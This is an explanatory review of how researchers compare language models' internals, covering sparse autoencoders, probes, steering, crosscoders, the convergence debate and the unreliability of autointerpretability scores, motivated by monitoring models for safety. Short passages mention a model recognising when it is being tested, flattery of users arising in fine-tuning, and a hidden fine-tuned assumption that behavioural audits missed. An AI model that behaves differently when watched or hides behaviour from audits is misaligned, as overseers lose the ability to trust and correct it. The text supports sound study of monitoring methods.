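# Confounds in Comparing the Internals of Differently Trained Language Models

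## What it means for one model's internals to be "cleaner"

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Researchers can study its output or its internals, which consist of the weights learned in training and the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Interpretability is the study of these internals. Much of the interest in it comes from AI safety, because a model's text can mislead and its activations might show what the text leaves out. Researchers have a reason to compare different kinds of models, since those with more readable internals should also be easier to check.

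One current claim of cleaner internals concerns mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to only a few of their many sub-networks (the experts), while an ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights every time. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that single neurons in mixture-of-experts models respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense ones, and proposes treating whole experts as readable units. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found the same tendency at comparable loss (the prediction error that training reduces), though only in toy networks with synthetic data. Testing such a claim requires knowing what "cleaner" means and what else differs between the models.

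### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unhelpful" might be one token in one model and two, "un" and "helpful", in another. For each token, the network carries a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer reads it and adds to it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, in which this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. A single entry rarely means much by itself. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than the vector has entries, so the features have to overlap.

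A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the overlap. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the standard version as

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),  x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activation, h holds the strength of each dictionary entry (ReLU sets negative values to zero), and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises switching on many entries at once. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. For example, a latent might be active on mentions of cake and inactive on nearly everything else. A "feature" is whatever in the model the latent is supposed to capture, though the latent may not match it.

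A probe is a simpler tool. To build one, a researcher collects activations on, say, a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, trains a classifier to separate the two groups, and tests it on new requests. Steering changes the activations instead of only reading them. The researcher adds a direction to the residual stream and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Adding the cake direction, for example, should make the model start bringing up cake.

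Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. They can then train it further to follow instructions, which produces an instruct model. A base model given a question about the capital of Peru may well continue with five more quiz questions, while an instruct model answers "Lima". Before the instruct model receives the question, software wraps it in a chat template, which uses special tokens and layout to mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. Some developers also use distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities. For example, a small model might learn arithmetic from worked solutions that a large one wrote.

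### Six senses of the word

"Cleaner" can mean that a dictionary reconstructs one model's activations better. This is measured by variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. The comparison only makes sense at equal sparsity, since a dictionary with more active latents per token can reconstruct activations more easily. Even then, the result depends on where in the model it is measured. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on three instruct models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and found that the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity varied across layers and components.

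"Cleaner" can also mean that people, or other models, can describe the latents. An autointerpretability score measures this. A judge model reads passages on which a latent is active, writes a description, and uses it to predict which unseen passages will activate the latent. A latent for the word "Tuesday" should score near the maximum, while one that fires on half of all contracts and a few recipes will score lower.

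Researchers who work with probes call a model's internals cleaner when two classes, such as true and false statements, lie farther apart in activation space. For steering, the cleaner model is the one where a push along a direction changes the intended behaviour and little else. Wang and colleagues used a score that partly measures this. A judge rates steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so if the concept is cake, text about cake that ignores the user's question scores zero.

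A fifth sense concerns circuits, the parts of a network that each suffice for one task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. For each of 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they pruned each network to the smallest part that still reached a set loss. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with comparable pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and they spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits checking by hand that the mechanism made sense.

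In the last sense, "cleaner" means having a more regular geometry. The directions for the days of the week might lie in order around a ring, or the step from a country to its capital might be the same for many countries. Researchers can also study geometry without a dictionary, by recording how similar a model's activations are for every pair of inputs. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, did this for 162 image networks and split each network's similarities into 50 dimensions. Human raters could find no meaning in 78% of the dimensions that seldom recurred in other networks, compared with 4% of those that recurred most.

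Some evidence suggests that interpretability and usefulness for steering are only loosely related. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by autointerpretability score and by steering score. The rank correlation was about 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and indistinguishable from zero among those with several hundred. When they kept only the latents most effective for steering, the relation disappeared. Because the study ranked SAEs rather than models, it does not prove that two models would rank differently on the two scores. But since the scores agree so loosely for SAEs trained on the same three models, agreement across unrelated models would be surprising. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026),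 a survey of 138 studies, also treats interpretability, faithfulness to the model's mechanism and usefulness for changing behaviour as properties that each need their own evidence.

An invented pair of 8B models, Alder and Birch, shows how a split result could look.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, 50 latents active per token | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Autointerpretability score | 0.71 | 0.82 |
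| Probe accuracy, harmful against harmless requests | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Steering score, 0 to 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Connections in the circuit that closes a string | 310 | 290 |
| Weekdays in order around a ring | yes | no |

These results are consistent with each other. Suppose much of the variation in Alder's activations comes from a few directions that track something trivial, such as whether a token is the first in the text. A dictionary can recover those directions with a handful of latents, which raises variance explained without improving anyone's understanding of the model. Suppose also that Alder's activations carry plenty of information about whether a request is harmful, but later layers make little use of it. A probe will find that information, but steering along the same direction will do almost nothing. Alder would therefore look cleaner in a paper that reported only variance explained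 and probe accuracy, even though someone who wants to edit behaviour should prefer Birch.

### What differs between two released models

A confound is something other than the claimed cause that also differs between the models and could produce the same result. Suppose Qwen3-8B gets higher autointerpretability scores than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and someone attributes the difference to distillation. Qwen3-8B also has a larger vocabulary, which could explain the whole difference if it makes latents easier to describe.

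The vocabulary is only one item on the list. The table draws on *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and the size of Llama's training set comes from *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025).

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | about 128,000 tokens | 151,669 tokens |
| Layers | 32 | 36 |
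| Attention | no extra normalisation | extra normalisation of queries and keys |
| Base frequency of the position encoding | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pretraining text | about 15 trillion tokens, 8% of them multilingual and 17% code; no markdown in the web text | 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, with synthetic text from earlier Qwen models |
| Instruction training | six rounds of fine-tuning and preference optimisation | distillation from a larger Qwen3 model, first on its answers, then on its output probabilities |
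| Chat template | Meta's own header and end-of-turn tokens | Qwen's own turn tokens, with a switch for a block of "thinking" before the answer |

Both models are labeled "8B" and have 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads, but a difference in score between them has at least seven possible causes. Some of the contrasts between the models are also less sharp than they look. Llama's training also involved distillation, as defined above. Meta's report describes most of the fine-tuning data as model-generated, and notes that the 8B model improved markedly when it trained on data from a larger model.

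Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared these same two models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They trained one shared dictionary on both models and had to align the two tokenizations before they could pair activations. When each model has a separate dictionary, the reliability of the scores is also a concern.

### Three kinds of claim

The claim a comparison is meant to support determines what the comparison has to hold fixed. The most modest claim is about two checkpoints (saved sets of weights), for example that Qwen3-8B scores higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a particular text at particular layers. This claim requires measuring both models with the same text, sparsity, dictionary size and judge. Their tokenizers and training data can differ, because those differences are part of what is being compared. A claim this narrow may be enough for a company choosing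 between just these two models for a product it has to monitor.

The claim that distillation made a model's internals more orderly is causal, so testing it requires models that differ only in training method. That means comparing two students with the same starting weights, tokenizer, prompts and template, only one of which learns from a teacher. Each also needs several training runs, because runs that differ only in their random seed give somewhat different results. Released models almost never come in such pairs. Gao and colleagues got closer by training both their sparse and their dense models themselves, on Python code, but they still had to decide what to hold equal. Forcing weights to zero makes a model worse at prediction at a fixed parameter count, so they matched the models on loss. Matching them on something else might well have given a ratio other than 16.

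Users, however, interact with a deployed system, which combines the weights with a template, a system prompt and settings. Qwen3-8B shows why claims about the deployed system should be kept separate from claims about the weights. By default, it writes out its reasoning in a thinking block before it answers. A developer can switch this off, and the template then inserts an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes. The weights are identical in both modes, but the tokens of the answer follow different text and so have different activations. A probe fitted in one mode may fail in the other. A study that supports a claim about the deployed system has to run each model with the template and settings it will have in use, whereas a causal study of the weights would remove the template or make it the same for both models. One experiment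 can therefore seldom support both kinds of claim. A paper that measures activations on plain web text and concludes that a chat product is safer to monitor is using evidence about the weights to support a claim about the deployed system.

### Earlier rankings of image networks

Researchers ranked image networks by interpretability years before anyone did so for language models. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the regions where each unit of a network was most active with hand-labelled regions for objects, textures, colours and other concepts, then counted the distinct concepts that at least one unit detected. ResNet ranked first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Their controls were good. They used only AlexNet or close relatives when they compared self-supervised training tasks, and they retrained one network from three random starts, which gave similar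 counts. They also randomly rotated the activations of one layer. The count fell by 80%, even though a rotation loses no information and a network that undoes it computes exactly what it did before. The architecture ranking was less well controlled. Tripling the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, with a few other changes, raised the count considerably at similar accuracy, so width may account for part of the ranking.

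Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested interpretability on people instead. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. The study collected over 130,000 responses across nine models and checked that participants were paying attention. Some of the models shared an architecture, such as a ResNet-50 trained on a million images and another trained on 400 million. Those two networks differed in training task as well as amount of data, since the first learned to sort images into classes and the second to match images with text. With natural images as the explanation, all nine models scored around 80%, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study.

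A participant with no understanding of the unit was assumed to be right half the time. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this by replacing the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because the weakly activating images let them rule out one answer. ResNet-50 had the higher raw score, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above its own baseline, by 27 points to ResNet-50's 23. Colin and colleagues then built a task with the same chance level for every model and ran it on six newer networks. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, a self-supervised model from Meta, but they scored lowest on it when asked to point to where its latents were active.

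## Four views on whether such comparisons can be trusted

Colin and colleagues reversed the ranking of two image networks just by correcting for guessing. Comparisons of language models can go wrong in more ways, and researchers disagree about what to do. Some expect capable models to develop much the same internals, so that one instrument could work on all of them. Others would compare a model only with the model it came from. A third group would test the instruments before ranking any models, and a fourth would start with the models' behavior and look inside only when that helps. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form.

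### Models converge, so one instrument can serve them all

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for convergence. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are approaching a shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a good model infers the objects that cast them.

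Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its inputs than a model that does one. If there is a best way, larger models are more likely to find it. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep a very large model from settling on an elaborate one of its own.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. In this world an event can appear as an image or as a sentence, and each image or sentence identifies its event exactly. Some training methods teach a model to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. The ideal solution to that task gives any two observations a and b vectors that satisfy

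⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

The left side is the dot product of the two vectors, which measures their similarity, and c is a constant. The right side is large when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict, as thunder and lightning do. Since each observation identifies one event, these probabilities are the same for images as for text, so an image model and a text model should learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues point out that the proof fails when observations lose information. For example, no photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

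Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real models by listing each input's k nearest neighbours in each of two models and counting what share appeared on both lists. The average over all inputs is a score from 0 to 1. Among 78 image models, the ones that did best on a range of tasks were also the most alike. Better language models were more similar to image models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with scores reaching 0.16. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, chance gives about 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance, but it means that the models share on average fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement.

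Part of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two confounds. Several popular similarity scores have a chance level that grows with the ratio of model width to number of inputs, so wider models look more alike even when their activations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, that would mean picking the best of 1,152 layer pairs, whose score will be high partly by chance.

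Gröger and colleagues' correction shuffles the inputs of one model, so that a caption about a bridge might be paired with a photograph of a cat, and repeats the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They count only the amount by which the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. The correction lowered the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to which, a weaker claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

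There are two disputes about that conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the nearest-neighbour score differs from the others in two ways, because it looks only at close neighbours and ignores exact distances. The paper introduces a score that ignores distances but covers the whole dataset. For each model, it joins all the inputs into one tree using the shortest possible links, then counts the links that the two models' trees share. Agreement on this score also remained after the correction and generally rose with model capacity. When shared links were given less weight the more the models disagreed about their length, agreement fell and the trend flattened. So models seem to converge on relations between inputs, near and far, and much less on distances.

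Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the shared neighbourhoods are very fine-grained. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, and an image model and a language model will both pick it. In a collection of millions, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption naming the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement between one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also found that recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests no longer align better with images, though the trend partly continues on the older tests that Huh and colleagues used.

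These results mainly concern text and images, and comparisons between two language models look more promising. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models of the same kind still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Six language models from different families also agreed closely on which captions within a single category of object were most alike, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

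Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They write a model's vector for an input X as

f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M) + noise

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes X has. A wolf, for example, is an animal, wild and usually grey. This list depends only on the input, so it is the same for every model. M lists how strongly a particular model weights each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and A contains the direction the model uses for each attribute. Inputs that share many attributes will be close in any good model, but how close depends on M and A, which differ between models. In line with this, Bangachev and colleagues found that SAE latents often agree across models better than raw activations. Subtracting each model's average activation and normalising the result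 also improved agreement.

If they are right, a shared instrument needs a separate translation for each model, because the directions differ even where the attributes match. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built such an instrument for four small language models with different tokenizers. It explained nearly as much variance as a separate SAE for each model. They treat convergence as background and do not claim to have proved it.

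*The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure does not establish shared content. Two models might both group photographs of cows together, one because of the cows and the other because of the grass. A researcher could not distinguish these cases just by looking at which photographs each model groups together, and would have to change the inputs, for instance by showing both models a cow on a beach.

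### Only a model and its ancestor are comparable

Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so it should change less. A base model and its instruct version usually share a tokenizer, an architecture and all of their pretraining data. If a researcher subtracts one from the other, what they share should cancel, leaving a short list of changes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this list could be easier to understand than a whole model. They add that worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user, often arise in fine-tuning, so safety researchers would also want to examine the list.

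Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compare model diffing to code review, in which a programmer reads only the lines that changed since the last version. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning preserves most of a model's structure, including a finding that SAEs trained on a base model largely work on its fine-tuned versions. They trained a crosscoder, a shared dictionary with a separate set of directions for each model, on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Of its million latents, between four and five thousand belonged to each model alone, and nearly all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in both.

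Neither group rules out comparing unrelated models. Lindsey and colleagues list the ability to compare any models as an advantage of crosscoders, and they tried one on three models of different sizes. A cautious reader might infer the strict rule from the argument about cancelling, since two models from different developers have no common starting point to subtract.

The argument also has problems when the models are related. Lindsey and colleagues could not easily interpret most of the latents specific to one model, and Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that such latents tend to be active too often and on too many unrelated things. Minder and colleagues traced many of them to the crosscoder's training penalty, which can make a concept look new when both models have it. Some entries in a short list of changes may therefore be mistakes.

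Cancelling what related models share can also hide too much. A programmer who reads only the changes assumes that someone checked the previous version, but nobody has checked a base model in that way. If the base model already recognises when it is being tested, and the instruct model has kept this ability, the subtraction will remove it from the comparison. Comparing related models shows what training changed, but not whether Qwen3-8B is easier to monitor than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

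### Calibrate the instruments before ranking any model

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ask only whether autointerpretability scores are reliable, meaning that they come out the same on repetition. An unreliable score cannot settle a comparison, so reliability has to be established before it is worth asking whether the score measures interpretability at all. They varied the source of the text, the random choice of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did on all four scores.

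Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found a problem that arises earlier, when the SAE dictionaries are trained. They trained SAEs on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed, and in one case just 30% of the latents matched. If we trained one dictionary on Llama and another on Qwen and found the same 30% match, we would learn very little about how the models differ.

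The result that poses the biggest problem for rankings comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on networks with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs got autointerpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs from trained networks. A high score therefore does not by itself show that a model has orderly internals. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including a randomised network as a baseline.

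None of these three studies ranked one released language model against another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared types of SAE within each of two models, and the differences between models might be larger than the differences between SAE types. They also found that average scores stayed fairly steady in most conditions, even though the scores of individual latents varied a lot. A ranking of models normally uses averages, so it may be more reliable than a list of the ten most interpretable latents. But a steady average could still measure the wrong thing, and the random networks are a reason to suspect that it sometimes does.

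### Start from behaviour

People mostly care about a model's internals because of what the model might do, so there is reason to compare behavior first. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same thousand prompts from real users. Another language model noted how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped the notes into general claims, such as that one model uses more tables. A judge then checked each claim against new answers. The method works through an ordinary interface, so it can compare closed models from rival companies without matching tokens or layers.

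This method did about as well overall as one that used an SAE. However, the SAE was attached to a separate model that read the answers, and neither method examined the internals of the two models being compared. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what access to those internals would have added.

Kempf and colleagues also report a case that both methods missed. One model had been fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman, and this assumption did not show up in its answers to the thousand prompts. They think access to internals could plausibly have revealed it, and they do not recommend their methods as the only basis for a safety audit. Their work therefore supports trying the simpler comparison of text first, and expecting anyone who proposes a more demanding method to show what it finds that the text comparison cannot.

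### Where the views part

*Are the scores stable?* People who insist on calibration should worry less if several teams scored the same models with different passages, judges and random seeds and got the same ranking. If the ranking changed with the seed, people who favour a single shared instrument would have to give up rankings based on it, though models might still be converging. Comparing only related models doesn't avoid this problem, since a crosscoder also depends on its seed and training data.

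People who expect convergence think researchers can match tokenizers and architectures, while people who compare only related models doubt it. One test would be to plant a known difference in one of two unrelated models, for example by training it to refuse questions about chess, and then check whether the shared instrument detects it without also flagging hundreds of meaningless differences. Success would be a good reason to stop requiring that compared models share an ancestor. If the instrument failed on unrelated models but worked on a base model and its fine-tuned version, convergence would look too weak to rely on. It would also look too weak if language models from different families no longer matched on fine distinctions once researchers compared them on millions of texts, as happened with text and image models.

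The effects of training can be confused with the effects of format, because an instruct model reads a chat template that its base model may never have seen. Even after Minder and colleagues had dealt with most of the false latents, 40% of the latents specific to the chat model were active mainly on template tokens. Anyone who relies on subtraction needs the differences to persist when both models read identical tokens, both with and without the template. If the differences disappeared without the template, a claim that instruction tuning had made a model's internals more orderly would be about formatting. This matters less to someone who starts from behaviour, because users always interact with the model through its template.

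*Do the reported differences exceed those in a null comparison?* Gröger and colleagues were testing claims of similarity, so they compared the real score with scores from shuffled inputs, where no relation exists. A claim of difference needs a comparison between models that do not differ in the relevant way, such as two training runs with the same recipe and different seeds. Suppose a crosscoder assigns 4,000 latents to an instruct model alone, and 3,500 to just one of two such runs. Most of the 4,000 would probably be meaningless, and people who compare related models would have to accept that much less of the confounding had cancelled than they thought. If the crosscoder assigned only 50 latents to just one of the two runs, people who insist on calibration would have far less to object to.

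People who start from behaviour would also want evidence that a method that passes this test can find something a comparison of text misses. The hidden assumption about the user's gender would be a fair test case. If better-chosen prompts revealed it just as reliably, there would be less reason to look inside the model.

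## Do interpretability scores measure the model or the measuring pipeline?

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another on Qwen3-8B, and the Qwen latents get an average autointerpretability score 0.05 higher. The difference could come from the models, but it could also come from which passages the judge saw, how software prepared the test questions, or each SAE's random initialization. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured these other influences and found that some were far larger than 0.05.

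### How a latent gets its score

The judge has two tasks, describing a latent and then predicting its activity from the description. Researchers can give these tasks to two language models, called the explainer and the scorer. Van der Ben and colleagues showed the explainer ten strongly activating passages of 32 tokens each. The explainer might describe the latent as "mentions of bacterial infections".

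The scorer's task has four main versions. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which ranges from −1 to 1, and guessing gives about 0. In detection, the scorer sorts passages into those that activate the latent and those that don't. The score is the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random inactive one (AUC or AUROC), and guessing gives 0.5.

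Fuzzing works on single words. Software marks some of the tokens in a passage, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. If "pneumonia" is marked, the scorer should answer yes for the infection latent. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and the score is high when the latent is most active on the passages that express it clearly. An infection latent that is also strongly active on cake recipes would get a lower purity score.

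### How far the pipeline moves the score

Van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the measuring pipeline at a time. They took text from four sources (two general web collections, Wikipedia and computer code), drew five random sets of ten passages for each latent, used two explainers, and paraphrased each description three times. They did this for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with roughly 100 to 270 latents in each condition. For comparison, they scored three SAE designs on each model.

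Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The between term is the variance due to lasting differences between latents, and the within term is the variance in one latent's score when conditions change. An invented example with three latents illustrates this.

| Latent | First draw | Second draw, reliable metric | Second draw, unreliable metric |
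|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Tuesday | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contracts | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

For the reliable metric, the between variance is 0.0875 and the within variance is 0.005, so the ICC is 0.0875 / 0.0925, or 0.95. For the unreliable metric, the ICC is −0.92. The ICC can be negative because the estimate of the between variance subtracts the variance expected from noise alone. Both metrics have a mean of 0.53, so a researcher who looked only at means would not notice the problem.

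Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor. When they changed the draw of passages, the ICC for simulation was −0.02 on Pythia and −0.05 on Apertus, and for detection it was 0.18 and 0.07. Simulation scores were much more stable when they paraphrased the description, with ICCs of 0.86 and 0.93. The ICC for fuzzing was at most 0.35 under every change. The explainer described one Pythia latent almost identically in all five draws, as algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet the latent's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so the variation must have come from the passages.

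They also estimated how much of the total variance each choice contributes. In the main text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and the SAE's design for less than 7%. The appendix has somewhat different figures, in percent:

| | Text source | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
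| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Some of the share for text source may reflect real differences, because a latent for legal language should behave differently on computer code. But reliability was also poor between the two web collections, where this explanation is weak. The shares are approximate and come from one layer of each model and a single scorer.

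The paper calls the last column "architecture", meaning the SAE's design and not the language model's. Using the result to doubt rankings of language models is therefore an inference, though the appendix allows a rough check of it. These are the mean simulation scores over all latents in each draw:

| Draw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
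| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

Most of the other averages in the study were steady, but these averages span 0.65. The three SAE designs on Pythia span only 0.15, from 0.602 to 0.756. On any single draw, the two models differ by at most 0.07. But someone who scored Pythia on the third draw and Apertus on the fifth would put Pythia ahead by 0.65, and swapping the draws would put Apertus ahead by 0.58.

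Ordinary sampling noise cannot explain this pattern, because with about 240 Pythia latents, independent draws should shift the mean by only about 0.02. Something about each draw must have affected nearly all the latents in both models in the same way, perhaps because the same random choice picked the same positions from every latent's list of passages. If so, scoring both models on the same draw removes most of the problem, but the problem remains when comparing scores from two separate papers.

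### What random networks can score

On a shared draw, a model with 160 million parameters and one with 8 billion got nearly the same simulation scores. One possible reason is that the score depends little on what a model has learned, as experiments by Heap and colleagues on random networks suggest. They took trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made two randomized versions of each. In the first, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. In the second, they kept only the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. They also used each model as it was before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated. They then trained SAEs on all the versions and computed fuzzing scores for 100 latents from each SAE.

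For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower.

SAEs trained on random networks probably score well because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for "trainers" or "papers" that a scorer will recognise easily. The later layers of a trained network also have latents that cover many words, such as one for economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy, which is zero when a latent is active on only one token and higher when its activity is spread more evenly over different tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that were spread over many tokens and still easy to describe.

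A model whose SAE learned mostly single-word latents could score higher on autointerpretability than a model whose SAE learned more abstract ones, though few people would call the first model's internals more informative.

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier results that seem to disagree with theirs. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that autointerpretability scores did separate trained from random networks, but those networks had only one layer, which fits the lower scores of the smallest random Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language suits an SAE because most words are rare, whereas useful chess concepts need not be rare. They allow that SAEs may find more in trained language models than in random ones, and claim only that the average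 score can miss the difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their most successful variant, each latent's direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 0.87 for autointerpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept from a single latent. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still expecting Parisians to speak French, it scored 0.73 against 0.72.

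That variant is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any other direction. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the SAE had plenty of room to learn. Stricter variants, which fixed either the directions or the rule for when each latent is active, cut variance explained from 0.85 to about 0.6. With the rule fixed, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for autointerpretability. The clearest failure was in the concept test, where completely random directions could match trained ones at 0.70. The dictionary had 73,728 latents, so almost any concept will have some that track it by chance.

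An SAE can explain most of the variance in a model's activations while missing most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Two language models could therefore have equal variance explained while their dictionaries miss very different features.

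### Test questions that give away the answer

A score is supposed to depend on the description of the latent. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how well a rule could do without the description, using fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE latents. When a passage activates the latent, Neuronpedia's software marks the most active tokens, about 1.9 on average. When it doesn't, the software marks a fixed number of tokens, which is usually larger because of how the software calculates it, about 3.6 on average. A rule can therefore do well just by counting marks.

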